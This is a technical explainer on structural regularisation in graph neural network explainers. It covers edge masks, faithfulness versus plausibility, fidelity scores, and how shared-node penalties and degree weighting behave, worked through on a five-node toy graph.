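# Structural regularisation and faithfulness in explanations of graph neural networks

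## Edge masks, and what it means for one to be faithful

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds or forum users joined by replies. Practitioners train GNNs to label nodes, predict missing edges, or classify whole graphs, for example by whether a molecule causes mutations. A trained GNN does not explain its predictions, so researchers run a second procedure, called an explainer. The explainer takes the trained network and one of its predictions, and assigns every edge of the graph a number between 0 and 1. These numbers form an edge mask, in which values near 1 mark edges as important to the prediction and values near 0 mark them as irrelevant.

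Explainers often mark edges scattered across the graph as important. Structural regularisation, a common remedy, adds a term to the explainer's loss that penalises differences in mask value between edges that share a node. This is meant to make the marked edges form one connected piece, which is easier to read. Whether such a piece is also a better account of what the network computed depends on how the mask enters the computation and on what "faithful" means.

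### Message passing on five nodes

GNNs work by message passing. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) describes each layer as three steps: the network computes a message for each linked pair of nodes, each node aggregates the messages from its neighbours, and an update function combines that aggregate with the node's own representation. After k layers, a node has information from up to k edges away (Bahi, 2026, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*).

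Take five nodes. Nodes a, b and c form a triangle, d hangs off c, and e hangs off d, so the edges are a–b, b–c, a–c, c–d and d–e. Each node carries a single number: 1 for e and 0 for the others. In each layer, every node adds its neighbours' numbers to its own. After the first layer d holds 1, which came from e, while c still holds 0. After the second layer c holds 1, which came from e by way of d. Suppose the network now turns c's final number h into a probability that c belongs to the class "part of a triangle", using p = σ(4h − 2), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With h = 1 the probability is 0.88. With h = 0 it would be 0.12. (A real GNN uses vectors and learned weights in place of these bare sums, but the route that information takes is the same.)

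An edge mask multiplies each message by its edge's mask value before the receiving node adds it up, while the network's own weights stay frozen. In the example this gives h = m(c–d) × m(d–e), where m is the mask value of an edge. Setting either value to 0 cuts e off from c. The three triangle edges can take any mask value without changing c's result, because the nodes at their ends have nothing to pass along. Some networks also use edge weights to filter and normalise what a node receives. *Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification* (2020) argues that in these networks the mask has to alter the filtering and normalisation as well.

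A mask is hard if every value is 0 or 1 and soft otherwise. Rounding each value to 0 or 1 at a chosen cutoff turns a soft mask into a hard one.

### The objective, and two ways of fitting it

Mask explainers mostly minimise a loss of the same general form, which *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) writes as a prediction loss on the masked graph plus a constraint on the mask. With the two usual constraints spelled out, it reads:

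L(m) = −log p(ŷ | masked graph) + α Σ m(e) + β Σ H(m(e))

Here ŷ is the class that the network predicted on the full graph, and both sums run over the edges. The first term is small when the masked graph still yields that prediction. The size term, with weight α, penalises the sum of the mask values, so that marking every edge no longer minimises the objective. The entropy term, with weight β, uses H(m) = −m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m), which is about 0.69 at m = 0.5, falls to 0.33 at m = 0.9 and vanishes at 0 and 1, so it pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1. In the five-node graph, the first term raises the values of c–d and d–e. The triangle edges contribute nothing to the prediction, so the size term drives their values to 0.

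Ying and colleagues derive the first term from information theory. They look for the subgraph that has the highest mutual information with the network's prediction, meaning the one that leaves the least uncertainty about it. A graph with M edges has 2^M edge subsets, which is 32 for the toy graph and more than a billion for a graph with 30 edges. Larger graphs have too many subsets to try them all, and gradient descent cannot work with choices that jump between 0 and 1. Ying and colleagues therefore relax the problem by letting each entry of the adjacency matrix (the table of which nodes are linked) take any value between 0 and 1. They interpret that value as the probability that the edge belongs to the explanation.

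In this relaxation, the explainer minimises the loss on the average subgraph, which is easier to compute than the quantity of interest, the average loss over subgraphs drawn from those probabilities. If the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality makes the first quantity a lower bound on the second, not an upper bound as Ying and colleagues claim when they justify the substitution. In the toy graph, with m(c–d) and m(d–e) both at 0.5, the loss on the averaged graph is 1.31, while the average loss over sampled graphs is 1.63. A soft mask can therefore look better than the subgraphs it represents. Ying and colleagues concede that real GNNs violate the convexity assumption, and defend the procedure by observing that it often finds good explanations. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) also notes this.

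GNNExplainer fits a new mask from scratch for each prediction. It starts with a matrix of free parameters, passes them through σ to get values between 0 and 1, and multiplies the adjacency matrix by the result. It then optimises the parameters with 100 to 300 steps of gradient descent and removes the mask values below a cutoff.

PGExplainer, which Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, trains one small network to output masks for many predictions. For each edge, the small network takes the representations that the GNN has computed for the two endpoints (plus that of the target node, if the task is to label a node) and returns a score ω. During training it turns the score into a mask value with a random draw ε between 0 and 1:

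m = σ((log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω) / τ)

The lower the temperature τ, the closer the values come to 0 or 1. For ω = 2 and ε = 0.5, the formula gives 0.60 at τ = 5, 0.73 at τ = 2 and 0.98 at τ = 0.5. Luo and colleagues lowered τ from 5 to 2 over training but no further, because nearly discrete samples can make the small network hard to train. They set the size weight to 0.05 and the entropy weight to 1.0. Once trained, PGExplainer explains a new graph in a single pass, up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer in their timings, which exclude PGExplainer's training time.

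### Independent edges and scattered explanations

Both methods assume that each edge is included in the explanation independently of the others. Luo and colleagues make this explicit by modelling the explanation as a Gilbert random graph, in which edges are drawn independently and the probability of a subgraph is the product of the probabilities of its edges. GNNExplainer makes the same assumption, where it is called a mean-field approximation.

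The independence assumption applies only to the draws. While the explainer fits the mask, edges do affect each other through the prediction, since raising m(c–d) helps only if m(d–e) is above 0. But if both values are 0.5, independent sampling selects both edges in a quarter of the draws and only one of them in half of the draws, and one edge on its own carries nothing to c. The size and entropy terms don't favour connected edges, because each is a sum over single edges. Three touching edges get the same penalty as three edges in different corners of the graph. The last step, keeping the k highest values or everything above a cutoff, also ignores position. PGExplainer's shared network may give neighbouring edges slightly closer values, since edges that meet at a node share that node's representation, but the loss doesn't require it.

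Ying and colleagues expected the explanation of a node label to usually be a small connected subgraph, because an edge with no path to the target node cannot influence the prediction. That holds for the mask as a whole, but applying a cutoff can disconnect the subgraph. If the explainer leaves c–d at 0.4 and d–e at 0.9, a cutoff of 0.5 removes c–d and leaves d–e disconnected. *GraphXAIN* (2024), which presents a method for turning GNN explanations into written narratives, reports that some nodes came out disconnected when GNNExplainer was limited to the seven most influential. For one target node, the explanation needed at least 14 nodes to be connected. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their reasoning does not apply to whole-graph predictions, because the network pools the representations of all nodes and an edge anywhere can contribute. Their fix was to keep only the connected piece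 that contained the target node, or the largest piece when explaining a whole graph, on the grounds that the correct explanations in all their datasets were connected.

People have wanted connected explanations for two reasons. One is to make explanations easier for readers to understand. *GraphXAIN* describes the disconnected views as fragmented and unintuitive, and Luo and colleagues propose an optional penalty on edges that share a node because, in many applications, the decisive motif (a small subgraph such as a ring or a chemical group) should be connected. The other is to capture how the network uses edges together. *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) faults most explainers for scoring edges independently and so missing their dependencies, and *GISExplainer* (2024) argues that edges act in coalitions, which a ranking of single edges cannot capture.

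The second reason is stronger, but it supports connectedness only when the coalition is connected. *EiG-Search* (2024) shows a molecule whose correct explanation is two separate NO2 groups, and a method that returns a single connected subgraph cannot find both.

### Faithful, plausible, sufficient, necessary

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output, while plausibility is how closely it matches people's expectations or an annotated answer. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) states that an explanation should identify the features that matter to the model, not to humans.

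The two differ in the toy graph. Its class is "part of a triangle", so an annotator would mark a–b, b–c and a–c. But the network has learned a different pattern, for example that triangle nodes in its training data happened to sit two steps from a node carrying a 1. Two standard scores expose the mismatch. Fid− measures sufficiency, which is whether the chosen edges alone preserve the prediction. It is the probability on the full graph minus the probability with only the chosen edges, and it should be near 0. Fid+ measures necessity, which is whether removing the chosen edges changes the prediction. It is the probability on the full graph minus the probability without those edges, and it should be large.

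| Edges in the mask | p, only these kept | p, these removed | Fid− | Fid+ | Annotated edges found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a–b, b–c, a–c | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| c–d, d–e | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 of 3 |

The triangle is perfectly plausible and entirely unfaithful. Both masks are connected, so connectedness gives no help in choosing between them.

A mask can also be nearly sufficient without being necessary. If c has a second marked node, at the end of its own two-edge path, h rises to 2 and p to almost 1. p is then 0.88 whether we keep only one of the paths or remove one, so each path is nearly sufficient but far from necessary. Usage of these terms also varies. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) ties Fid+ to necessity, as above, but Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, mention in passing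 that Fid+ is also called sufficiency. For soft masks, Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, average each score over 99 cutoffs instead of choosing one.

Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, derived bounds that hold for every explainer on a given task, and found full sufficiency unattainable on most of the language, protein and molecular datasets they tested. Where it is unattainable, a poor Fid− partly reflects the task. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) shows that both scores can also be distorted because they are computed on graphs unlike any in the network's training data.

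Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, define faithfulness over a neighbourhood of inputs. They take a node and slightly altered copies of it (small changes to its features, or a few rewired edges), apply the same explanation to each, and average the distance between the network's output on the full graph and on the masked one:

(1/|K|) Σ ‖f(G′) − f(t(E, G′))‖₂ ≤ δ

K is the set containing the node and its copies, G′ is the graph around each one, f is the network, t(E, G′) is G′ with the explanation E applied as a mask, and δ is a very small constant. If e's number in the toy graph drops from 1 to 0.8, the network's probability falls to 0.77. With the path mask applied, it also falls to 0.77, but with the triangle mask it stays at 0.12. On nine real-world datasets, Agarwal and colleagues found that random baselines, particularly one that picks edges at random,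 scored about as well on faithfulness as the leading explainers, and sometimes better.

The main results for GNNExplainer and PGExplainer measure plausibility. Both papers score an explainer by how well its edge values pick out the motif that determined the label, and Proszewska and Siddharth's table of what earlier papers evaluated lists neither sufficiency nor necessity for either method. Assessments of plausibility depend heavily on the annotation, as they did for MUTAG, a dataset of 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. Ying and colleagues counted it as a success when GNNExplainer highlighted a carbon ring together with NH2 and NO2 groups. A year later, Luo and colleagues counted carbon rings in GNNExplainer's output as a fault, because rings appear in both classes of molecule. Neither paper reports removing the ring to see whether the network's prediction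 changed.

### Three meanings of "consistency"

Papers on structural regularisation often promise more consistent explanations, and the word covers three properties.

The shared-node penalty compares edges that meet at a node, such as a–c and c–d, for agreement only within a single mask. "Smoothness" is a clearer name for it.

*Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses "consistency" to mean repeatability, so identical inputs should receive identical explanations. This can fail because some explainers start from a random mask and adjust it using only the prediction as a guide. In the version of the toy graph with two marked nodes, a size weight of 0.1 makes the loss lower for keeping one path than for keeping both, and the loss is the same whichever path is kept. The choice of path depends on the starting values, so two runs can return masks with no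 edge in common.

Agreement between explanations of similar inputs is usually called stability or robustness. Agarwal and colleagues call an explanation stable if it is very close to the explanation of a slightly altered copy of the input, provided the alteration leaves the prediction unchanged. Proszewska and Siddharth score stability separately from consistency across conditions such as random initialisation.

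None of the three properties implies another, and none implies faithfulness. An explainer that gave every edge of every graph the value 0.5 would be perfectly smooth, repeatable and stable, but its mask would cut the predicted probability on the original five-node graph from 0.88 to 0.27.

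## Writing a penalty that ties edges sharing a node

A shared-node penalty supplies the comparison between touching edges that the size and entropy terms lack. Papers call it a connectivity constraint, a connectivity incentive or a smoothness term. Most versions fit the form

R(m) = Σᵢ wᵢ Σ ρ(m(e), m(f))

The outer sum runs over the nodes i, and the inner sum over the pairs of edges e and f that meet at i. The function ρ measures how much two mask values differ, and wᵢ is the weight of node i. The explainer adds λR(m) to its loss, where λ is the penalty weight.

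Luo and colleagues proposed such a term for PGExplainer but gave only ρ, the formula for a single pair of edges, with no sum over pairs and no node weights. They also left the term out of their main comparison, so *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists it as an optional part of PGExplainer's loss. Anyone who implements the term has to choose how to sum over pairs and weight nodes, and these choices change its effect.

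### The pairs, and the line graph they form

A line graph has one node for each edge of the original graph, and a link between two nodes when the edges they represent share a node. In the five-node graph of the previous section, nodes a, b and d each join one pair of edges, c joins three pairs, and e, which has a single edge, joins none. The line graph of this example therefore has five nodes and six links.

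Evans and Lambiotte (2009), in *Line Graphs, Link Partitions and Overlapping Communities*, used this construction to group the links of a network into communities by running ordinary node-clustering methods on the line graph. The same approach works for edge masks, because a penalty on edges that share a node becomes a penalty on neighbouring nodes of the line graph, which is a well-studied object. Evans and Lambiotte build the line graph from the incidence matrix B, which has a row for each node, a column for each edge, and a 1 wherever the edge touches the node. For two different edges e and f, Σᵢ B(i,e)B(i,f) is 1 if they share a node and 0 if they don't.

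Evans and Lambiotte cite a theorem by Whitney that the line graph determines the original graph completely, except that a triangle and a star with three edges have the same line graph. The toy graph contains both shapes. The edges a–b, b–c and a–c form a triangle, and the edges a–c, b–c and c–d form a star around c. Each set becomes three mutually linked nodes in the line graph, so a penalty that weights all pairs equally is the same for the triangle and the star.

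Software often stores an undirected edge twice, once per direction. PGExplainer's small network takes the two endpoints in order, so it can give c–d and d–c different values. Averaging the two before computing the penalty gives the edge a single value. Luo and colleagues' notation, (i,j) and (i,k), literally suggests matching pairs on the first node alone. If the software stores only one direction, this would leave the pair (c,d) and (d,e) out of the penalty, even though the two edges meet at d.

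For node labels, the penalty should sum only over edges within the network's reach of the target node. Suppose the toy graph had one more edge, e–f. A two-layer network cannot carry anything from f to c, so e–f has no influence on c's prediction, and the size term alone would drive its mask value to 0. But e–f shares a node with d–e, so the penalty ties their values together. If d–e is at 1 and the penalty is the squared difference, the loss for e–f is αm + λ(1 − m)², which is smallest at m = 1 − α/(2λ). When λ equals the size weight α, e–f gets a mask value of 0.5 even though it cannot affect the prediction. Luo and colleagues extract the neighbourhood within reach of the target node before they train the explainer.

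### Cross-entropy rewards decisiveness as well as agreement

For two touching edges with mask values p and q, Luo and colleagues use the cross-entropy

H(p, q) = −[(1 − p) log(1 − q) + p log q]

Their motivation is that if one edge belongs to the explanation, an edge that touches it should belong too. Cross-entropy normally serves to train classifiers, where p is a fixed label and only q can move. Here the explainer can move both, and that changes how the formula behaves. It splits into two parts:

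H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of a single edge, the same function as in the entropy term. D(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to q. Only D measures disagreement between the two values, and it is 0 if they are equal and positive otherwise.

| p, q | Entropy of p | Divergence | Cross-entropy | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
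| 0.9, 0.2 | 0.325 | 1.146 | 1.471 | 0.49 |
| 0.2, 0.9 | 0.500 | 1.363 | 1.863 | 0.49 |
| 0.9, 0.7 | 0.325 | 0.116 | 0.441 | 0.04 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 | 0 |

Two edges that agree exactly at 0.5 receive a larger penalty (0.69) than two edges at 0.9 and 0.7 (0.44). Two edges at 0.9 still receive a penalty of 0.33, and the penalty is zero only when both edges reach 0 or both reach 1. It also depends on the order of the edges, so the pair 0.9 and 0.2 gives 1.47 or 1.86 depending on which comes first. Luo and colleagues give no rule for the order, but adding the penalties for both orders removes the ambiguity.

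The gradients show where the formula takes a pair:

∂H/∂p = log((1 − q)/q)

∂H/∂q = (q − p)/(q(1 − q))

The slope in p depends only on q. When q is above 0.5, the slope is negative, so gradient descent raises p, however high p already is. At p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, the slopes are −0.85 and −0.95, and both edges rise. A penalty on disagreement alone would lower the edge at 0.9 toward the one at 0.7.

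With the order reversed, the edge at 0.7 rises (slope −2.20) and the edge at 0.9 at first falls (slope 2.22). If the penalty includes both orders and the explainer takes small steps on the scores behind the mask values, the higher edge falls by less than 0.01 before it starts to rise, and both edges then move towards 1. This happens because the divergence has zero slope once two edges agree, so only the entropy acts, pushing the pair away from 0.5. A pair that agrees below 0.5 falls to 0 for the same reason.

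The entropy part therefore duplicates the explainer's entropy term, but unevenly across edges. If d(u) is the degree of node u, meaning the number of edges that meet there, then with both orders included, the entropy of an edge u–v enters the penalty d(u) + d(v) − 2 times. An edge between two nodes of degree 10 gets 18 extra copies, while an edge in the middle of a chain gets only two. Raising λ thus also raises the effective entropy weight, most of all at high-degree nodes. According to *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, the entropy term in GNNExplainer has no effect in expectation at initialisation, and afterwards only speeds up the descent towards 0 or 1, in a direction that the first gradient step determines. The copies inside the cross-entropy presumably do the same more strongly, reinforcing that initial direction whether or not it was justified.

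The two parts have also been confused in software. The documentation of DGL, a programming library for GNNs, describes a PGExplainer setting named coff_connect as entropy regularisation that constrains the connectivity of the explanation, with a default of 0.0005. In the DGL source code, this number multiplies the average entropy of individual edges, which does not compare edges with each other. Raising the setting therefore pushes edge values closer to 0 and 1 but does not tie neighbouring edges together.

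### Measuring disagreement alone

Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, removed the entropy part on purpose. Their method explains a whole class instead of a single prediction: it generates a graph that the GNN assigns to the class with high confidence. Its connectivity incentive is

R = Σᵢ Σ D(Pᵢⱼ‖Pᵢₖ)

where the inner sum runs over all j and k among the neighbours of i, and Pᵢⱼ is the yes-or-no distribution under which the edge i–j exists with probability σ(ωᵢⱼ). Wang and Shen chose the divergence over the cross-entropy to decouple each edge's own entropy from the connectivity incentive. Because j and k run over all neighbours, every pair appears in both orders, and the two orders together simplify to

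D(p‖q) + D(q‖p) = (p − q)(ω(p) − ω(q))

where ω(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) is the score that σ turns into p. For 0.9 and 0.7 this gives 0.2 × 1.35 = 0.27. The slopes are 3.57 at the higher edge and −2.30 at the lower one, so the two edges approach each other, and any pair of equal values costs nothing.

The squared difference (p − q)² is simpler still. Its slopes at 0.9 and 0.7 are 0.4 and −0.4. In practice the explainer adjusts the scores, which multiplies each slope by m(1 − m), or 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.21 at 0.7. The higher edge therefore moves less, and the two meet at about 0.84. If the explainer adjusted mask values directly, they would meet at the mean, 0.8.

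The same factor makes the squared penalty behave differently from the logarithmic ones once edges have settled. With p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, the slope of both H(p, q) and D(p‖q) with respect to q's score is q − p = −0.98, while the slope of the squared difference is 2(q − p)q(1 − q), or about −0.02. A squared penalty therefore hardly moves an edge that has settled near 0, whereas a logarithmic one still pulls it towards its neighbour at nearly full strength. That pull is useful if the edge settled in the wrong place, but harmful if the network used one edge and ignored the other.

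Both logarithmic forms are infinite when one edge in a pair has a mask value of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0, so an implementation has to keep the values away from 0 and 1. The DGL code does this for its entropy term by squeezing the mask into the range from 0.01 to 0.99 before taking logarithms. In that range, the largest possible penalty for a pair is 4.56 with cross-entropy and 0.96 with the squared difference.

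It also matters whether ρ compares probabilities or random draws. Wang and Shen apply the divergence to the probabilities σ(ω). Luo and colleagues write their formula in terms of the sampled mask values, which contain noise. Suppose the temperature is low enough that the draws are practically 0 or 1, and two edges have probabilities p and q. The expected squared difference between independent draws is then

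p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

The expected squared difference between hard draws is 0.5 when both probabilities are 0.5, even though they are equal, and 0.18 when both are 0.9. Its slope in p is 1 − 2q, so at 0.9 and 0.7 minimising it raises both probabilities, just as minimising H(0.9, 0.7) does. A squared penalty on hard draws therefore again pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, which the squared form was supposed to avoid. To penalise disagreement alone, an implementation has to apply the squared penalty to the probabilities themselves.

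Replacing every mask value m with 1 − m leaves all of these measures unchanged, so they give the same penalty to the mask that marks the path c–d–e and the mask that marks the triangle a–b–c. Any preference between the two must come from the other terms of the loss.

### Ties that run through nodes

Two published terms are close relatives of the shared-node penalty, but neither compares touching edges directly. Wang, Chen and Kabir (2025), in *Explaining Fine-Tuned LLMs via Counterfactuals*, give mask values to nodes as well as edges, and pull each edge towards a weighted mean of its two end nodes:

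(1/|E|) Σ [m(u–v) − (w(u)m(u) + w(v)m(v))/(w(u) + w(v))]²

|E| is the number of edges, and the weights w depend on the type of node. The model they explain is a fine-tuned language model that receives a graph of bioinformatics tools and files as text, so theirs is not a GNN explainer, although the formula would work in one. They introduced the term to avoid completely isolated edges and nodes, and gave it a coefficient of 5.0.

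In this term, two edges at a node affect each other only through the node's own value, so the tie is looser. In the toy graph with equal weights, if m(c) = 0 and m(d) = m(e) = 1, then c–d can take the value 0.5 and d–e the value 1 without a penalty, although they meet at d. The looseness is limited, because an edge at 1 avoids a penalty only if both its end nodes are at 1, and every other edge at those nodes must then be at 0.5 or above to avoid one. The slope of the term with respect to an edge's value is 2/|E| times the gap between that value and the weighted mean of its end nodes' values. A GNN explainer without a node mask would need a substitute for the node values, such as the mean of the edge values at each node.

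Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *DyExplainer*, work with graphs that change over time. They train the GNN together with a layer of attention values, one for each edge, which serve as the explanation. Their consistency term is contrastive, meaning that it rewards similarity within chosen pairs relative to other pairs. For a node i, a neighbour p and a sample of nodes j that have no edge to i, it is

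−log [ exp s(i,p) / (exp s(i,p) + Σⱼ exp s(i,j)) ]

Here s(i,p) is the similarity between rows i and p of the attention matrix. Row i contains the attention values of node i's edges and is 0 wherever the graph has no edge.

Because of those zeros, if s is a dot product, only the common neighbours of two nodes contribute to their similarity. Nodes c and d in the toy graph have an edge but no common neighbour, so their similarity is 0 whatever the mask. Nodes c and e have no edge but share the neighbour d, so their similarity is m(c–d) × m(d–e). With c as i, d as p and e as the only j, the term is 1.31 for the mask that marks the path and 0.69 for the mask that marks the triangle. The penalty therefore favours the triangle mask, which leaves out the only edges the network used.

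Adding edges from each node to itself would soften this effect by giving neighbouring rows some overlap. The effect is weaker in graphs with many triangles, where connected nodes often share neighbours. Connected nodes never share a neighbour in a tree or a six-membered carbon ring. The term assumes homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to resemble each other, and is better understood as an assumption about nodes than as a substitute for tying edges.

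### Hubs, and how to weight them

A node of degree d is shared by d(d − 1)/2 pairs of edges, which is 3 pairs at degree 3, 45 at degree 10 and 4,950 at degree 100. In a graph with one hub of degree 100 and a hundred nodes of degree 3, the hub supplies 94% of all pairs, so an unweighted sum over pairs mostly measures how uniform the mask is around that one node. Dividing the sum by the total number of pairs doesn't help, since it only rescales λ.

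For the squared difference, the effect has an exact form. Let m̄ be the mean mask value of the edges at a node. Expanding the squares and collecting terms gives

Σ over pairs (m(e) − m(f))² = d Σ m(e)² − (Σ m(e))² = d Σ (m(e) − m̄)²

The sums after the first equals sign run over the d edges at the node. At c in the toy graph, with c–d at 1 and the other two edges at 0, the mean is 1/3, the squared deviations add up to 2/3, and three times that is 2. The direct count agrees: two of the three pairs differ by 1. The slope for an edge u–v is

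2[d(u)(m − m̄(u)) + d(v)(m − m̄(v))]

so the pull towards the local mean grows in proportion to the degree. A hub's edges feel it far more strongly than the edges of an ordinary node, even when they deviate equally from their mean.

Evans and Lambiotte met this problem in the line graph, where a node of degree d becomes a cluster of d mutually linked nodes. They judged that this gives hubs too much prominence and proposed dividing the weight of each link by d − 1 or by d. They justified d − 1 with a random walk over edges. A walker that moves to any adjacent edge with equal probability usually leaves through the end with the higher degree. Weights of 1/(d − 1) describe a walker that picks one of the two ends at random and then another edge at that end, so both ends count equally. The same weighting is common for collaboration networks, where a paper with many co-authors is thought to link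 any two of them less closely than a paper with few.

The table shows the squared penalty with each of these weights and one further option. The last two columns give the penalty for a node when one of its edges is at 1 and the rest are at 0.

| Weight per pair | Total weight, degree 3 | Total weight, degree 100 | Cost, degree 3 | Cost, degree 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4,950 | 2 | 99 |
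| 1/d | 1 | 49.5 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 1/(d − 1) | 1.5 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 2/(d(d − 1)) | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

Without weights, marking a single edge at the hub adds about fifty times as much to the penalty as marking one at an ordinary node. If the network's decision depends on one reply to a busy forum user, an unweighted penalty will tend to remove that reply from the explanation or spread the marking over the user's other replies. Giving every node the same total weight, as in the last row, overcorrects, because the edges of a hub can then differ with almost no penalty. The weight 1/(d − 1) is a sensible default because it gives a lone marked edge the same penalty at any degree above 1. It also limits the cross-entropy, since each edge's entropy then enters at most once per end. The sum has to skip nodes of degree 1, which have no pairs, to avoid dividing by zero.

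Whether to weight the sum by node degree hardly matters for molecules, where a carbon atom has at most four bonds and so at most six pairs of edges. It also matters little in GNNInterpreter, which uses an unweighted sum. That method starts from a graph in which any two nodes may be joined, so if the sum covers all potential neighbours, every node has the same degree and a weight would only rescale λ. The choice does matter when a reader copies the formula into an explainer for social networks, where node degrees vary widely.

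Another remedy, from spectral graph theory, is to normalise the graph Laplacian, but it has a side effect. Put the mask values into a vector m. Let C be the adjacency matrix of the line graph, and K the diagonal matrix that counts how many other edges each edge touches. The matrix L = K − C is the line graph's Laplacian, and mᵀLm is the unweighted sum of squared differences over all touching pairs. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025) uses a Laplacian penalty on a graph of neurons that fire together in a language model. It warns that high-degree nodes can dominate the unnormalised version, and recommends the normalised Laplacian, which rescales by degree.

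For edge masks, the usual symmetric normalisation replaces each squared difference by

(m(e)/√K(e) − m(f)/√K(f))²

Two equal values are then penalised whenever their edges touch different numbers of other edges. In the toy graph, c–d touches three edges and d–e touches one, so with both at 1 the pair adds (0.58 − 1)² = 0.18 to the penalty. A mask with every edge at 1 has a total penalty of 0.21, although all its values are equal. The penalty also favours higher values on edges that touch many others. Weighting the pairs by 1/(d − 1) reduces the influence of hubs and still gives uniform masks a penalty of zero.

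### Computing the sum in one pass

Listing all pairs can take a lot of memory and time because the number of pairs at a node grows roughly with the square of its degree, which is also why hubs dominate. *Line Graphs of Weighted Networks for Overlapping Communities* (2009), which extends Evans and Lambiotte's method to weighted networks, estimates the memory and time required at roughly ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, the mean squared degree divided by the mean degree. This approximates the number of links in the line graph per edge of the original graph; the exact ratio is lower by 1. For the toy graph it is 4.4/2 − 1 = 1.2, or six links for five edges. A star with 10,000 edges has 49,995,000 pairs.

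The squared penalty can be computed without the list of pairs, because the identity above expresses each node's contribution as dQ − S², where S is the sum of the mask values at the node and Q is the sum of their squares. The program makes one pass over the edges, adding m to S and m² to Q at both ends of each edge. It then combines the totals node by node and applies any degree weight. The work grows with the number of edges instead of the number of pairs, and since the result is an ordinary differentiable expression, computing gradients takes the same order of work.

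The logarithmic forms allow the same shortcut, because each is a sum of products of one quantity per edge. Let W be the sum of the scores ω = log(m/(1 − m)) at a node, and P the sum of the products mω. With both orders included, the node's contribution is

divergence: dP − SW

cross-entropy: P − SW − (d − 1) Σ log(1 − m)

For two edges at 0.9 and 0.7, these rearranged sums give 0.27 and 1.21, the same as adding up the pair formulas. The rearrangement matters for GNNInterpreter because a graph of n nodes with all potential edges has n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 pairs of edges that share a node. Wang and Shen count on the order of n² operations per sampled graph in their running-time analysis. A literal sum over pairs would exceed that, but the rearranged sum stays within it. An absolute difference |p − q| has no such product form and requires sorting the values at each node.

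Subtracting two large totals can lose precision. If a hub has 10,000 edges with values all near 0.5, then dQ and S² are both around 25 million, where single-precision numbers are 2 apart, so rounding error can exceed a penalty of a few units. Computing each node's mean first and then summing the squared deviations from it in a second pass avoids this problem. The second pass doubles the computation, which still grows only with the number of edges.

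Contrastive terms such as DyExplainer's don't reduce to node totals in this way, because they take the logarithm of a sum over many other nodes. Wang, Luo and colleagues describe their term as very time-consuming to compute on large graphs, and compute it only for a selection of nodes. GNNExplainer has to evaluate the sum in a pairwise penalty at every optimisation step of every explanation, while PGExplainer has to do so only during training.

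## Building structure into the explanation instead of penalising its absence

A shared-node penalty competes with the other terms of the explainer's loss, so a large enough improvement in those terms can outweigh it. Other methods avoid this competition by restricting which masks the explainer can return, or by scoring something larger than a single edge. Some explain a network that is already trained, as GNNExplainer does. Others train the network together with a module that selects edges, which allows a stronger claim, that the selection is faithful because the network uses nothing else.

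### Edge weights from node scores

An explainer can learn a score s between 0 and 1 for each node and derive the edge weights from these scores, for instance as w(u,v) = s(u)s(v). All edges at u then share the factor s(u), which caps their weights but doesn't make them similar. In a star whose centre has the score 0.9 and whose three leaves have the scores 1, 0.5 and 0, the edge weights are 0.9, 0.45 and 0. If the centre's score is 1, each edge weight equals the score of its leaf, so a star can take any mask.

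The formula does restrict graphs with cycles. In a ring of four nodes, the weights of two opposite edges have the same product as the weights of the other two, because each product contains all four node scores. Three edges therefore cannot have weight 1 while the fourth has weight 0. When every node score is 0 or 1, the mask contains every edge between nodes with score 1. A mask that includes edges a–b and b–c must then include a–c, even if the network uses only the first two.

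Node scores don't guarantee connectedness either. In the five-node graph of the earlier sections (a triangle a, b, c with a tail c–d–e), if c scores 0 and every other node scores 1, the marked edges are a–b and d–e, which don't touch. The method takes little compute and has no penalty weight to tune, but it isn't a substitute for comparing edges that share a node.

### Searching only connected subgraphs

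Yuan, Yu and colleagues introduced SubgraphX in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021). It requires every explanation to be a connected subgraph. The search starts from the whole graph and removes nodes one at a time, considering only subgraphs that remain connected. The toy graph has 18 connected sets of nodes, but the number can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. SubgraphX therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores removals that have led to high-scoring subgraphs so far.

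The score is an approximate Shapley value, a measure from cooperative game theory. SubgraphX treats the candidate subgraph as one player and the nearby nodes as the others. It switches random groups of the other players on and off, and averages how much adding the candidate raises the predicted probability. In the toy graph, where the network labels c by the number that arrives from e, the candidate {c, d, e} raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.88 whether a and b are on or off, so its score is 0.76. The triangle {a, b, c} scores 0. Each explanation requires many runs of the network.

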